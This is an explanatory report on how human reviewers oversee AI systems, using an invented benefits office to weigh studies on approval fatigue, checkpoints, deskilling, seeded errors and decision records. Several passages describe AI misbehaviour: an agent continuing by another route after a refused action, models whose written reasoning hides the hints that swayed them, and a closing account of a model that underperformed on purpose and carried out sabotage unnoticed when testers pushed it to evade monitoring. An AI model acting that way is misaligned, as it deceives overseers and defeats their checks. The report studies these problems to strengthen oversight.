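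Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. The thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 for defects caught and 3.49 for defects missed, but the useful signal was how a participant's rating compared with their usual one. A benefits office could ask officers whether they checked a claim more or less closely than usual, which would be more informative than asking whether they are sure.

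Participants who had just seen a visible failure fixed 12 of 24 silent defects on the next task. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful, but only briefly. The results don't fit that explanation very well. If the extra care simply wore off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, the rate among participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round, but it fell to 9%. The difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty, but the 11 results came from only six people.

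Seeing their results may have helped participants more. After the first round, they learned which of their solutions were right, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. They made extra checks about as often as before but targeted them better, and their confidence barely changed. Practice could also explain the improvement, because every participant got the feedback.

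The sample was small, and 23 of the 36 participants rated themselves intermediate programmers. The six beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and the seven advanced programmers 57%, while experience with agents made no difference. Success also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rate of 39% is weak evidence about other kinds of work. The tasks were short and had no real consequences, which may have made participants careless. But two thirds of the tasks contained an error, a far higher share than most people meet at work, which may have made participants suspicious.

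### How developers supervise agents at work

Software developers have used agents longer than most professions, so their habits give some idea of how people supervise agents outside the laboratory. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers supervised agents by setting rules before a task, planning the task with the agent, watching the agent work, and reviewing the result.

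They rarely watched. Most put their effort into planning and into dividing the work into small pieces that they could review afterwards. Even then, reviewing was hard because they had not written the code, and each correction could change other parts, so they had to read it all again. Many used shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
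- They skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier.

Developers who rely on passing tests will miss silent defects. The interviews don't show how much harm the shortcuts caused, though, and some developers took them deliberately. They let agents work freely on prototypes, while one who worked on a larger system read and approved every line. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. If developers didn't watch the agent during longer tasks, more steps would go unread.

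Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. Such figures are often taken as signs of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to requests because they have so many to approve.

An experiment in the same post gives better evidence of fatigue than the 97% approval rate. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their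 own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support making automatic screening of commands the default.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that participants may approve repeatedly because they are tired or have a deadline. A tool that learns from past approvals could wrongly count these approvals as evidence of trust.

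Approval requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing trouble with people's files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. These are all reports of problems, so they don't show how often agents cause them.

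### Pushed out of the loop, or stepping in when needed

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that in this kind of supervision, "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and messages faster than anyone can read them. Constant requests for approval wear down the supervisor's attention, and she also loses the skill to judge the work because the agent does it for her (the next section covers that loss).

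They add that the agent could also get worse if developers count approvals as successes and train on them. A tired supervisor then rewards whatever is easiest to approve, such as a confident summary or an oversimplified plan. The next version of the agent produces more output of this kind, which makes careful review even less likely.

The testers refused fewer dangerous commands as requests piled up, which supports the argument about attention. The argument about training is a hypothesis that depends on developers using approvals in this way without checking them against the quality of the work. Mitchell and colleagues present no new experiment, and part of their evidence on agents comes from the developer interview study, which Passi also co-wrote.

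The opposing view is that nobody needs to review every step, and that experienced people are right to step in only when something needs their attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best data for this view. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Claude Code also sometimes stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

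Neither side wants people to approve every step, and Mitchell and colleagues propose reserving people's attention for decisions that need it. The two sides disagree about whether a supervisor will notice when she is needed.

The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that she will. Someone who has switched off permission requests can only object by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if she objected no more often than before. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). They could see and respond to those problems, but people have no reason to interrupt over a defect they can't see.

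Stepping in by exception is therefore a sensible way to handle visible problems, but the office needs scheduled checks for everything else. It should not assume that irreversible steps are as rare in its own work as in Anthropic's count. Nearly half of the actions in that count were in software engineering, where developers can usually undo a change, and Anthropic used its own model to classify which actions were irreversible. In the benefits office, every claim ends with a letter, so at least one step in 40 (2.5%) has effects the office may be unable to undo.

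### Approving plans or actions

A supervisor can approve the agent's plan once or its actions one by one. People seem to consider plans more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission requests. This may be partly because plans come with much more information, while most permission requests in commercial products show a single line of raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). However, users may also reject a plan that has no errors because they prefer a different approach.

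Approving a plan also does not catch mistakes made later. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, 37 of the 95 original mistakes arose when someone defined the task or an agent made or changed its plan. The other 58 arose while the agents were carrying out the work, interpreting results or checking them, so a supervisor who checked only the plan would have missed them. An office that approves plans should also compare the finished work with the plan.

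Software can screen individual actions more consistently than a tired person. Anthropic's screening blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that its testers mostly let through. That comparison covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often safe commands get blocked. Screening for danger also wouldn't stop an agent from mistaking a monthly wage for a weekly one, because looking up a wage and multiplying it are harmless actions.

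An agent that is refused an action may continue by another route, as one person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* saw after refusing several requests. An officer who doesn't want the agent to contact an employer should therefore forbid all contact, not just refuse one email.

Several permitted actions can also together have a forbidden result. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a claimant's medical file and to write to employers, but not to tell an employer about an illness. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares approval screens, one of which links each request to earlier steps and shows their combined consequence.

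### Checkpoints before irreversible steps

At a checkpoint, the agent must stop until a person has reviewed its work. Mitchell and colleagues propose a checkpoint before every consequential action, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Neither recommendation is based on a trial that compared different checkpoint placements.

In the benefits office, the agent could stop before it sends a letter and before it contacts an employer, since that contact tells the employer that the person has claimed benefits. If it contacts employers in 200 cases a month, officers would have 1,200 stops to review instead of 40,000. At 30 minutes each, the reviews would take 600 of the 750 hours available. Adding more checkpoints would leave less time for each review, and eventually the stops would become routine requests again.

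Wang and colleagues' results suggest adding an early checkpoint as well. If half of the mistakes enter in the first 18% of the work, they enter within the first seven of the agent's 40 steps. An officer who confirms the income figure at step 8 can catch a misread wage before the agent builds on it. This check would not catch mistakes that enter later.

Developers also use "checkpoint" for a saved copy of the agent's state that they can return to after a failure. Restoring this copy would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. Restoring a copy also doesn't undo actions such as sending a letter. The supervisor has to correct whatever caused the failure before the agent restarts.

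### Evidence that could expose a defect

The supervisor can ask what would show that the work was wrong, rather than whether it looks right. In the silent-defect experiment, participants fixed 26 of the 35 defects for which they had produced revealing evidence, and only 2 of the other 36. Part of this difference is expected, because it is hard to fix a defect without first finding it. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test whether requiring such evidence would help, though they suggest that future systems point out which requirements nobody has tested.

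When the agent proposes a refusal, the benefits office could require it to attach the payslip, the pay period and the matching tax record. Before she reads the agent's reasons, the officer could also write down what would make the refusal wrong. She needs a specific possibility to look for, such as "the wage is monthly", rather than a general reminder to "check the income".

The agent can help write tests, but it should not be the only one to choose them. Another option is a separate AI that looks for evidence the agent hasn't used. In Wang and colleagues' study, an AI annotator judged that such a checker might have caught the mistake in 74% of the failed runs, but nobody reran the tasks with the checker to test this.

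### Limiting parallel agents

A person who runs several agents at once can give less attention to each. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when necessary. For work that affects other teams, he goes back to reviewing each action. This is one customer's habit, reported by a vendor, so it is not enough to set a general limit on parallel sessions.

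The time a proper review takes gives an upper limit. If an agent works for *T* minutes on a task and then waits while the supervisor reviews it for *r* minutes, she can keep up with at most

1 + *T* ÷ *r*

agents. With 45 minutes of work and 15 of review, that is four, and she has no time left for anything else. If she cuts her reviews to 7.5 minutes, she can supervise seven. The office would finish more claims and she might feel just as sure of them, as the participants who missed silent defects did. It should therefore find out with test claims how long officers need to catch errors, and set the number of agents from that time.

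## Keeping skill and performance from declining over time

A pair that performs well in its first test can perform worse a year later, even if nobody has changed the procedure. Experienced officers lose practice because the AI now drafts the decisions they used to write, and new officers may never learn to judge a claim without it. The supplier may also replace the model, and the claims can change, for instance when a new law extends eligibility to people whose circumstances the AI has rarely processed.

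### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill in this way comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks possible polyps on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after the software was installed.

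The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate was 28.4% in the three months before the software arrived (795 colonoscopies). In the three months afterwards, it was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies that doctors did with the software off, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

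Something other than the AI may have caused the fall in detection rate. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests a heavier workload could explain it. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

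The workload explanation is weaker than it looks because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed time for the diagnostic colonoscopies that the study counted. But the suspension also let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and these patients may have differed from the earlier ones. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

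In the later period, doctors with the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the AI may have only partly made up for what the doctors had lost. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

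| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | Unaided, later | When the later test took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | While they used AI on other days |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | After the clinics removed the AI |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | After the clinics removed the AI |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been (0.76 to 1.12). That range allows a modest loss, but not one as large as the Polish ratio of 0.69. The rise among inexperienced doctors largely disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. These doctors also had well over a year to gain experience, which could hide a loss.

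Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was real but fades once the AI is gone. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese-registered study, is evidence against even a temporary effect. One centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection without AI did not decline. The colonoscopy studies together give little support for a lasting loss of skill. They are compatible with doctors looking less carefully while they are used to having help, which is also a problem for an office whose AI is sometimes unavailable.

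### Learning with an AI at hand

There is stronger evidence that AI can keep people from learning a skill in the first place, because some of it comes from randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python weekly for at least a year. They completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz on the library.

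The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group's score was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter, though headlines described it as "17 percent lower". The AI group wasn't significantly faster either. One likely reason for the gap in scores is that people working without AI ran into more errors and had to understand the library to fix them, as The Decoder notes.

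Developers' quiz scores seemed to depend on how they used the AI. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The developers chose how to use it, so part of the difference may be that keener learners were more likely to ask conceptual questions. They also took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they would know after months of work.

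Studies of other tasks have found similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school students, in which a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites an experiment in which programmers with unrestricted AI were as productive as those with structured help. When both groups later had to maintain software without AI, the unrestricted group failed 77% of the time, compared with 39% for the structured group.

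AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes another trial, in which 968 people practised empathic communication while the AI only assessed and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, though it studied only six doctors. Trainees still have to examine whatever a polyp detector flags, but they have little left to do when a chatbot writes their code. A benefits office could have new officers write their own decisions and then have the AI criticise those decisions.

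### Which losses weaken oversight

People stop using some skills without harm. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) use the term *skill reallocation* for what happens when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, and people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. They think this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

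The benefits office can therefore judge each skill by whether an officer would need it to notice that the AI is wrong, or to take over if the AI stopped working. Nobody is worse off if officers forget how to add up twelve payslips by hand, because a simple program can do the sum. But they still need to be able to tell a monthly payslip from a weekly one to catch the AI's most damaging mistake.

Deskilling and failure to gain a skill both weaken oversight when the skill passes this test. Failure to gain the skill is probably more serious. An officer who once judged claims unaided has a skill to relearn, and the office can compare her work with her earlier results. A newcomer has no such skill to relearn and no earlier unaided results, so the office may not notice the missing skill until its experienced staff retire.

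The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* goes further and argues that a better AI can weaken oversight because the overseer gets less practice. This is an opinion article, and the colonoscopy results show that such a decline isn't inevitable. Still, it reasonably recommends that institutions take responsibility for having people work regularly without the system, as airlines do when they require pilots to fly manually.

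### When a better model makes the pair worse

Officers also learn where a particular AI tends to go wrong, and an update can make that knowledge misleading. Suppose the invented benefits office handles claims from 200 self-employed people and 800 employees a month. The old model makes 60 of its 100 errors on the self-employed. Officers have noticed this, so they check those claims closely and catch 80% of the errors. They have learned to trust the model on employees' claims, where they catch only 10% of the errors.

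The supplier then delivers a model that makes 80 errors instead of 100. It makes far fewer errors with the self-employed but more with employees, and the officers keep their habits.

| (invented figures) | Old model: errors | Caught | New model: errors | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed (200 claims) | 60 | 48 | 10 | 8 |
| Employees (800 claims) | 40 | 4 | 70 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 52 | 80 | 15 |

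The number of AI errors that reach a letter rises from 48 to 65. If officers also wrongly change 10 correct proposals in both cases, the AI's correct answers rise from 900 to 920, but the pair's fall from 942 to 925. The detection rate drops from 52% to 19%, although every officer works as she did before.

The office could easily overlook this. With 1,000 test claims before the update and another 1,000 after it, chance alone could change the pair's score by about 22 claims, more than the 17 it lost. The problem is easier to detect in the results for employees, where the share of claims with an uncaught AI error rose from 4.5% to 7.9%, more than chance would normally explain. The office should therefore split its results by type of claim, and run both models on the same past claims to list those that only the new one gets wrong. Officers who see that list before the update goes live will know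 where to look for the new model's errors.

A change in the mix of claims can have a similar effect even if nobody updates the model. Gaube and colleagues list *model drift*, a decline in an AI's performance over time, among the risks that overseers must watch for. If the number of self-employed claimants doubled to 400 and the number of employees fell to 600, the old model would make 150 errors instead of 100. Officers with the same habits would let through 51 of these errors, hardly more than before, but only if they had time to check twice as many claims closely.

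### Practice and testing without the AI

The pair's finished work reveals little about the officer's own skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) argues that competitive programmers who use AI to support their practice can produce the same output as those who use it to replace practice. The study followed 10,419 users of a practice website from 2018 to 2025. The patterns suggest that supervised contests without AI admit people who use it to support their practice and exclude people who use it as a substitute. The study is observational, but the contests illustrate the kind of occasional test without AI that an office needs.

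Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, since a good result for the pair can hide a decline in the human's own performance. The benefits office could test its five officers without AI by having each decide 20 past claims a quarter from the original files. The 100 results would show the office's unaided accuracy to within about 7 percentage points if it is near 85%. At an hour a claim, the test would take the office about 33 hours a month.

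Officers also need to practise between tests. If they did this by deciding 50 live claims a month without the AI, claimants would get about three more wrong decisions a month, based on the first section's figures (officers alone get 85% right and the pair 91%). The office can avoid most of these extra errors by revealing the AI's proposal after the officer has decided but before the letter goes out, and sending disagreements to a colleague. None of the studies above compared different amounts of practice, so the office has to use its quarterly tests to find out how much is enough.

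### Seeded errors

Unaided tests don't show whether an officer checks the AI's work day to day. To find out, the office can deliberately add known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, to the workflow.

Airports have long done this in baggage screening, where it is called *threat image projection*. The X-ray machine adds a fake image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real bag. If the screener reports it, she sees a message that the threat was artificial, and if she lets the bag through, she sees a message that she missed it. Supervisors use the results to monitor performance and plan training. The fake images also let screeners see threats more often, which helps because people are more likely to miss rare targets.

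A benefits claim is harder to fake than a picture of a knife, so the office should start from errors that the AI has really made:

1. Take a closed claim in which an appeal or a later check exposed a mistake by the AI. Remove identifying details and change the dates.
2. Restore the AI's wrong proposal and put the claim in the normal queue.
3. Add an equal number of closed claims with correct proposals, or officers will learn to reject any file that looks recycled. These also measure the false-override rate.
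4. Block the letters in the software, whatever the officer decides.
5. Tell her the result the same day and show her where the evidence was.

To estimate a detection rate *p* to within a margin *w* at 95% confidence, the office needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *w*²

seeded errors. For a rate near 50% and a margin of 10 points, that is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 96. Other rates need fewer, because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50%. A margin of 5 points needs 384.

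Ninety-six seeded errors a quarter is 32 a month, or about six per officer. They are mixed with 32 correct claims a month, and at 45 minutes per claim, the 64 claims take 48 hours. The result describes the office as a whole, because each officer sees only about 19 seeded errors in the quarter and her personal rate is therefore uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way.

Detecting a decline takes more data than measuring a level. Two quarterly detection rates, each based on 96 seeded errors, can differ by up to 14 percentage points through chance. The office would need nearly 400 seeded errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%. A running total, or *cumulative sum*, makes better use of small numbers, and *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* used one to track its doctors. If the expected detection rate is 50%, the office adds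 0.5 for each miss and subtracts 0.5 for each catch. The total fluctuates around zero while performance is stable, and rises by about 10 for every 100 seeded errors if the rate has fallen to 40%.

Seeded errors test officers only on the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, which cannot include a silent defect that nobody has discovered. Officers may therefore catch most seeded errors and still miss more important ones. The office should keep rereading the original files of 50 random claims a month and add any new kind of error it finds to its collection.

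### What a low override rate means

Override rates cost nothing to collect, which makes them tempting to use alone. But officers may rarely override because the AI is rarely wrong, or because they have stopped checking. Consider two invented offices with 1,000 claims each:

| (invented figures) | Office with a good AI | Office with absent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 20 | 100 |
| Errors that officers correct | 16 | 16 |
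| Correct proposals that officers spoil | 4 | 4 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of overrides that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong letters | 8 | 88 |

These offices differ in the proposals that officers accepted. Checking whether the overrides were justified wouldn't show this, since 80% are right in both. Someone who rereads 50 randomly chosen accepted claims from each office will probably find no errors in the one with the good AI and about four in the other. Seeding errors would also reveal the difference, with detection rates of about 80% and 16%.

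A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. A fall after an update is a good sign if errors among accepted claims have also fallen, but a warning if they haven't. A rise can mean that the AI has got worse or that officers have lost confidence in it. The office should therefore always report the override rate with the error rate among accepted claims.

### The cost and ethics of planting errors

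The unaided test takes 33 hours a month, the seeded claims take 48, and rereading 50 original files takes 50. The total of 131 hours is more than a sixth of the invented office's 750 review hours. Senior officers also have to prepare the claims. A small office can save time by sharing test claims with others or by measuring over six months instead of three, though the longer period means it would notice a decline later.

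Planting errors means deceiving staff about individual claims, but the office can still tell officers that it plants them, roughly how many there are and what happens to the results. It only needs to keep secret which claims are affected. Airport screeners, for example, know that some of the threats they see are fake.

The results shouldn't decide anyone's pay or job. An officer who catches 7 of 19 seeded errors in a quarter has a measured detection rate of 37%, but her true rate could be between about 16% and 62%. Punishing her would be unfair, and it would encourage her colleagues to hunt for planted claims and rush the real ones. A low score is a good reason to offer her practice and ask whether she has enough time.

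Seeding can also make officers think the AI is worse than it is. If the AI makes only 20 errors in 1,000 claims, adding 32 seeded errors more than doubles the number officers see. They may then override more correct proposals, which harms real claimants. If the false-override rate rises after seeding begins, the office should seed fewer errors and tell officers the AI's actual error rate.

### When to retrain, rearrange or stop

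An office should set its thresholds before the results come in, or a manager who likes the system can explain away each bad quarter. No single number suits every office, since the right threshold depends on how much harm an error does. The invented office might use these:

| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy falls below 78%, from 85% in the larger initial test | Officers have lost the skill, or newcomers never acquired it | Retrain, with more unaided practice and feedback |
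| Unaided accuracy holds, but detection of seeded errors falls by more than 14 points | Officers lack time, attention or a motive to check | Rearrange the work, for example with fewer claims per officer |
| After an update, uncaught errors rise in one type of claim | Officers' habits fit the old model | Show officers the new errors, and have a second officer check that type until a retest |
| Officers spoil more correct proposals than they correct wrong ones, in two tests running | Review does more harm than good | Limit review to claims where officers do better than the AI |
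| The pair is less accurate than officers alone, or wrongful refusals put people's homes at risk and nobody can find the cause | The system is unsafe to use | Stop |

With two quarterly measures and these margins, the office can expect a false alarm about once every five years. Retraining can begin at once, because extra practice does little harm if the alarm was false. An expensive reorganisation should wait for a second result. Unexplained refusals that could make people lose their homes are a reason to stop immediately.

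After any update, the office should repeat the initial three-arm test. It can run the new model alone on past claims before the model goes live, which takes little staff time. Testing officers and the model together takes longer, so the office could start with the types of claim on which the old and new models differ most. It should also ask the supplier to announce every change, and rerun a fixed set of claims each week to check for unannounced ones.

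An office can stop using an AI model only if it has a workable alternative. Suppose the pair now makes 820 correct decisions in 1,000, fewer than the 850 that officers once made alone. If the officers' unaided accuracy has since fallen to 780, switching the AI off would add 40 wrong decisions a month. The office should therefore check how accurate officers currently are without the AI before switching it off, and keep the previous version of the model available until the new one has passed its test.

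## Recording and disclosing what the human and the AI each contributed

Most of the tests in the previous sections need information that the finished letter doesn't contain, such as what the officer thought before she saw the AI's proposal, or which model version produced it. Nobody can reliably reconstruct this information months later, so the office has to record it as the work happens. The office also has to decide who may see which parts of the record.

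### What the officer, the auditor and the claimant need

Before the officer decides, it helps her to know which page a figure came from, which pages the AI couldn't read and how confident the AI is. She has no time to read a technical log for each of ten claims a day, and a log that marked the seeded errors would ruin the test. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends selective transparency, with cues that suit the field, the task and the user.

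Auditors look at many claims after the event, so they need the original files, the model versions, the officers' first answers, and the proposals that officers accepted as well as those they changed. They also need to be free to report what they find. In 2020 the UK exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but met with non-disclosure agreements.

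Claimants need to know which facts the office relied on, why those facts led to a refusal, what part the AI played and how to challenge the result. The model version is of no use to them, and telling them the AI's confidence could do harm, because someone who reads that the AI was 94% confident might not appeal against a refusal based on a misread wage.

A claimant can't tell from one letter whether the office's review works in general. The researcher Johann Laux, whose proposal the EDPS describes, wants institutions to publish the results of tests of their human oversight and say whether it is genuine or symbolic. The invented office could, for example, publish its detection and false-override rates.

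### The decision record

A *decision record* is a log of what the AI proposed, what the human thought before and after seeing the proposal, and what the pair decided. The table shows an invented example, for a claim in which the AI misread a monthly wage as weekly.

| Field | What to record | Claim 412 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Documents in the file, and which of them the AI processed and the officer opened | 12 pages. AI: all except page 9, a handwritten letter. Officer: all |
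| Model version | Model, instructions and date of the last change | Version 3.2, instructions of 1 March |
| AI's proposal and confidence | The original draft, saved before anyone edits it | Refuse, 94%: "weekly income of £400, page 6" |
| Officer's first answer | Her answer and reason, saved before the proposal appears | Grant: "low monthly wage" |
| Time spent | When she opened the file, gave her first answer and signed | 9:05, 9:58, 10:14 |
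| Changes | Differences between the AI's draft and the letter | Outcome reversed, "weekly" changed to "monthly", one paragraph replaced |
| Reasons | Why she accepted or changed the proposal, with a page number | "Payslip on page 6 covers 1–30 April" |
| Final decision | Outcome and signature, with any appeal result added later | Grant, signed by officer 3, no appeal |

Software can fill in everything except the first answer and the reasons. It should lock the first answer once the proposal appears and add later corrections as new entries, so the original stays visible. If the office asks for first answers only on refusals and a random sample of grants, the field for other claims should read "not asked", because an auditor could mistake a blank for a lost answer.

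An agent that takes 40 steps needs a more detailed record. Data & Society recommends making it easier to connect a final output to the work that produced it. In the benefits office, each figure in the letter could link to the step where the agent found or calculated it. The officer could then go straight from "£400" to the payslip it came from.

### What an auditor can infer

The record of claim 412 shows that the officer favoured a grant before she saw the AI's proposal, and that she kept to it. It doesn't show whether she was right. To find out, the auditor has to check the dates on the payslip on page 6.

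First answers are even more useful for proposals that officers accept, where nothing else in the record separates agreement from giving way.

Recorded times can rule out a full review but can't confirm one. A 600-word draft takes about two and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so if the officer signs 15 seconds after opening it, she hasn't read it all. If she signs after ten minutes, she may have studied it or taken a phone call. A click on "I have reviewed this file" doesn't confirm a review either.

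The amount of text each side wrote is also a poor measure of who decided. On claim 412 the AI wrote most of the final letter, yet the officer reversed the outcome. On another claim she might rewrite every paragraph without questioning the decision to refuse it.

The reasons field needs the most caution, because people don't always know what influenced them. An officer who writes "I formed my own view" may sincerely believe it even if the AI's advice changed the decision. Barot describes a 2021 experiment led by Susanne Gaube in which doctors received advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a human. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but good advice improved their diagnoses and bad advice worsened them under either label. In Ben Green's 2019 experiment with a tool that predicts reoffending, people could not accurately judge their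 own performance or the algorithm's.

A reason she writes after signing is more likely to be a rationalisation, since she has a decision to defend. The office should ask for the reason before she signs and require a page number, so that someone can check the reason against the file. Comparing it with her first reason also helps. If she first wrote "low monthly wage" on claim 412 and then signed a refusal because of "high weekly income", the auditor could ask what new evidence had changed her mind. If there was none, the AI's draft probably changed it.

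### Privacy and staff surveillance

A full record can harm both the claimant and the officer it describes. It may copy the claimant's medical and financial details into another database, and it lets a manager follow the officer's day minute by minute. In an office with five officers, removing their names gives little protection, because colleagues can easily guess who handled which claims.

The office can reduce the first risk by storing links to documents instead of copies, and the second by collecting less data. Three recorded times per claim are enough to reveal a 15-second approval. Keystrokes or webcam images would probably add little, just as eye tracking added little in the silent-defect experiment. Close monitoring could also make the data less reliable, because officers who know that managers rank them by reading time can leave files open while they do something else.

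If a manager used AI to analyse the records and rate the officers, that software could itself be a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, whose list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. Officers should be able to see their own records, and the office should say in advance who else can. The office can delete the recorded times after each quarterly audit where the law allows, and keep the other fields until the appeal deadline passes.

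### Why opening the AI does not open the pair

If the supplier made the AI completely transparent, anyone could trace its proposal on claim 412 to the misread wage. That would fully explain a refusal, but not the office's decision to grant the claim, which also depended on the officer noticing the dates on the payslip and trusting them more than the AI's 94%. A colleague who missed the dates might have signed the refusal, and the explanation of the AI would have been the same.

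The two invented officers in the reliance test are a more extreme case, because nothing inside the AI could explain the gap between their final scores.

*Human-artificial interaction in the age of agentic AI* proposes keeping the communication between human and machine observable. This shows more than a transparent model would, because it includes the officer's questions and the AI's replies. It still misses whatever she noticed or ignored without typing anything, though first answers and reliance tests give indirect evidence of that.

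### A model's written reasoning as a record

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. An office could save this text as the AI's half of the record. Its value depends on whether it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

An AI's stated reasoning often leaves out something that influenced its answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added text hints that favoured a particular answer. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning never mentioned the hints. Some models even wrote that they saw no hint when they had demonstrably used one.

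*Lie to Me* (2026) describes other tests, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrase it or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. If an inserted mistake makes no difference, the model probably didn't depend on that step. Faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so an office can't assume a good result on maths problems will hold for benefits claims. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can detect a problem by reading the text. Reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out a key factor.

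Newer models aren't necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The accompanying model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

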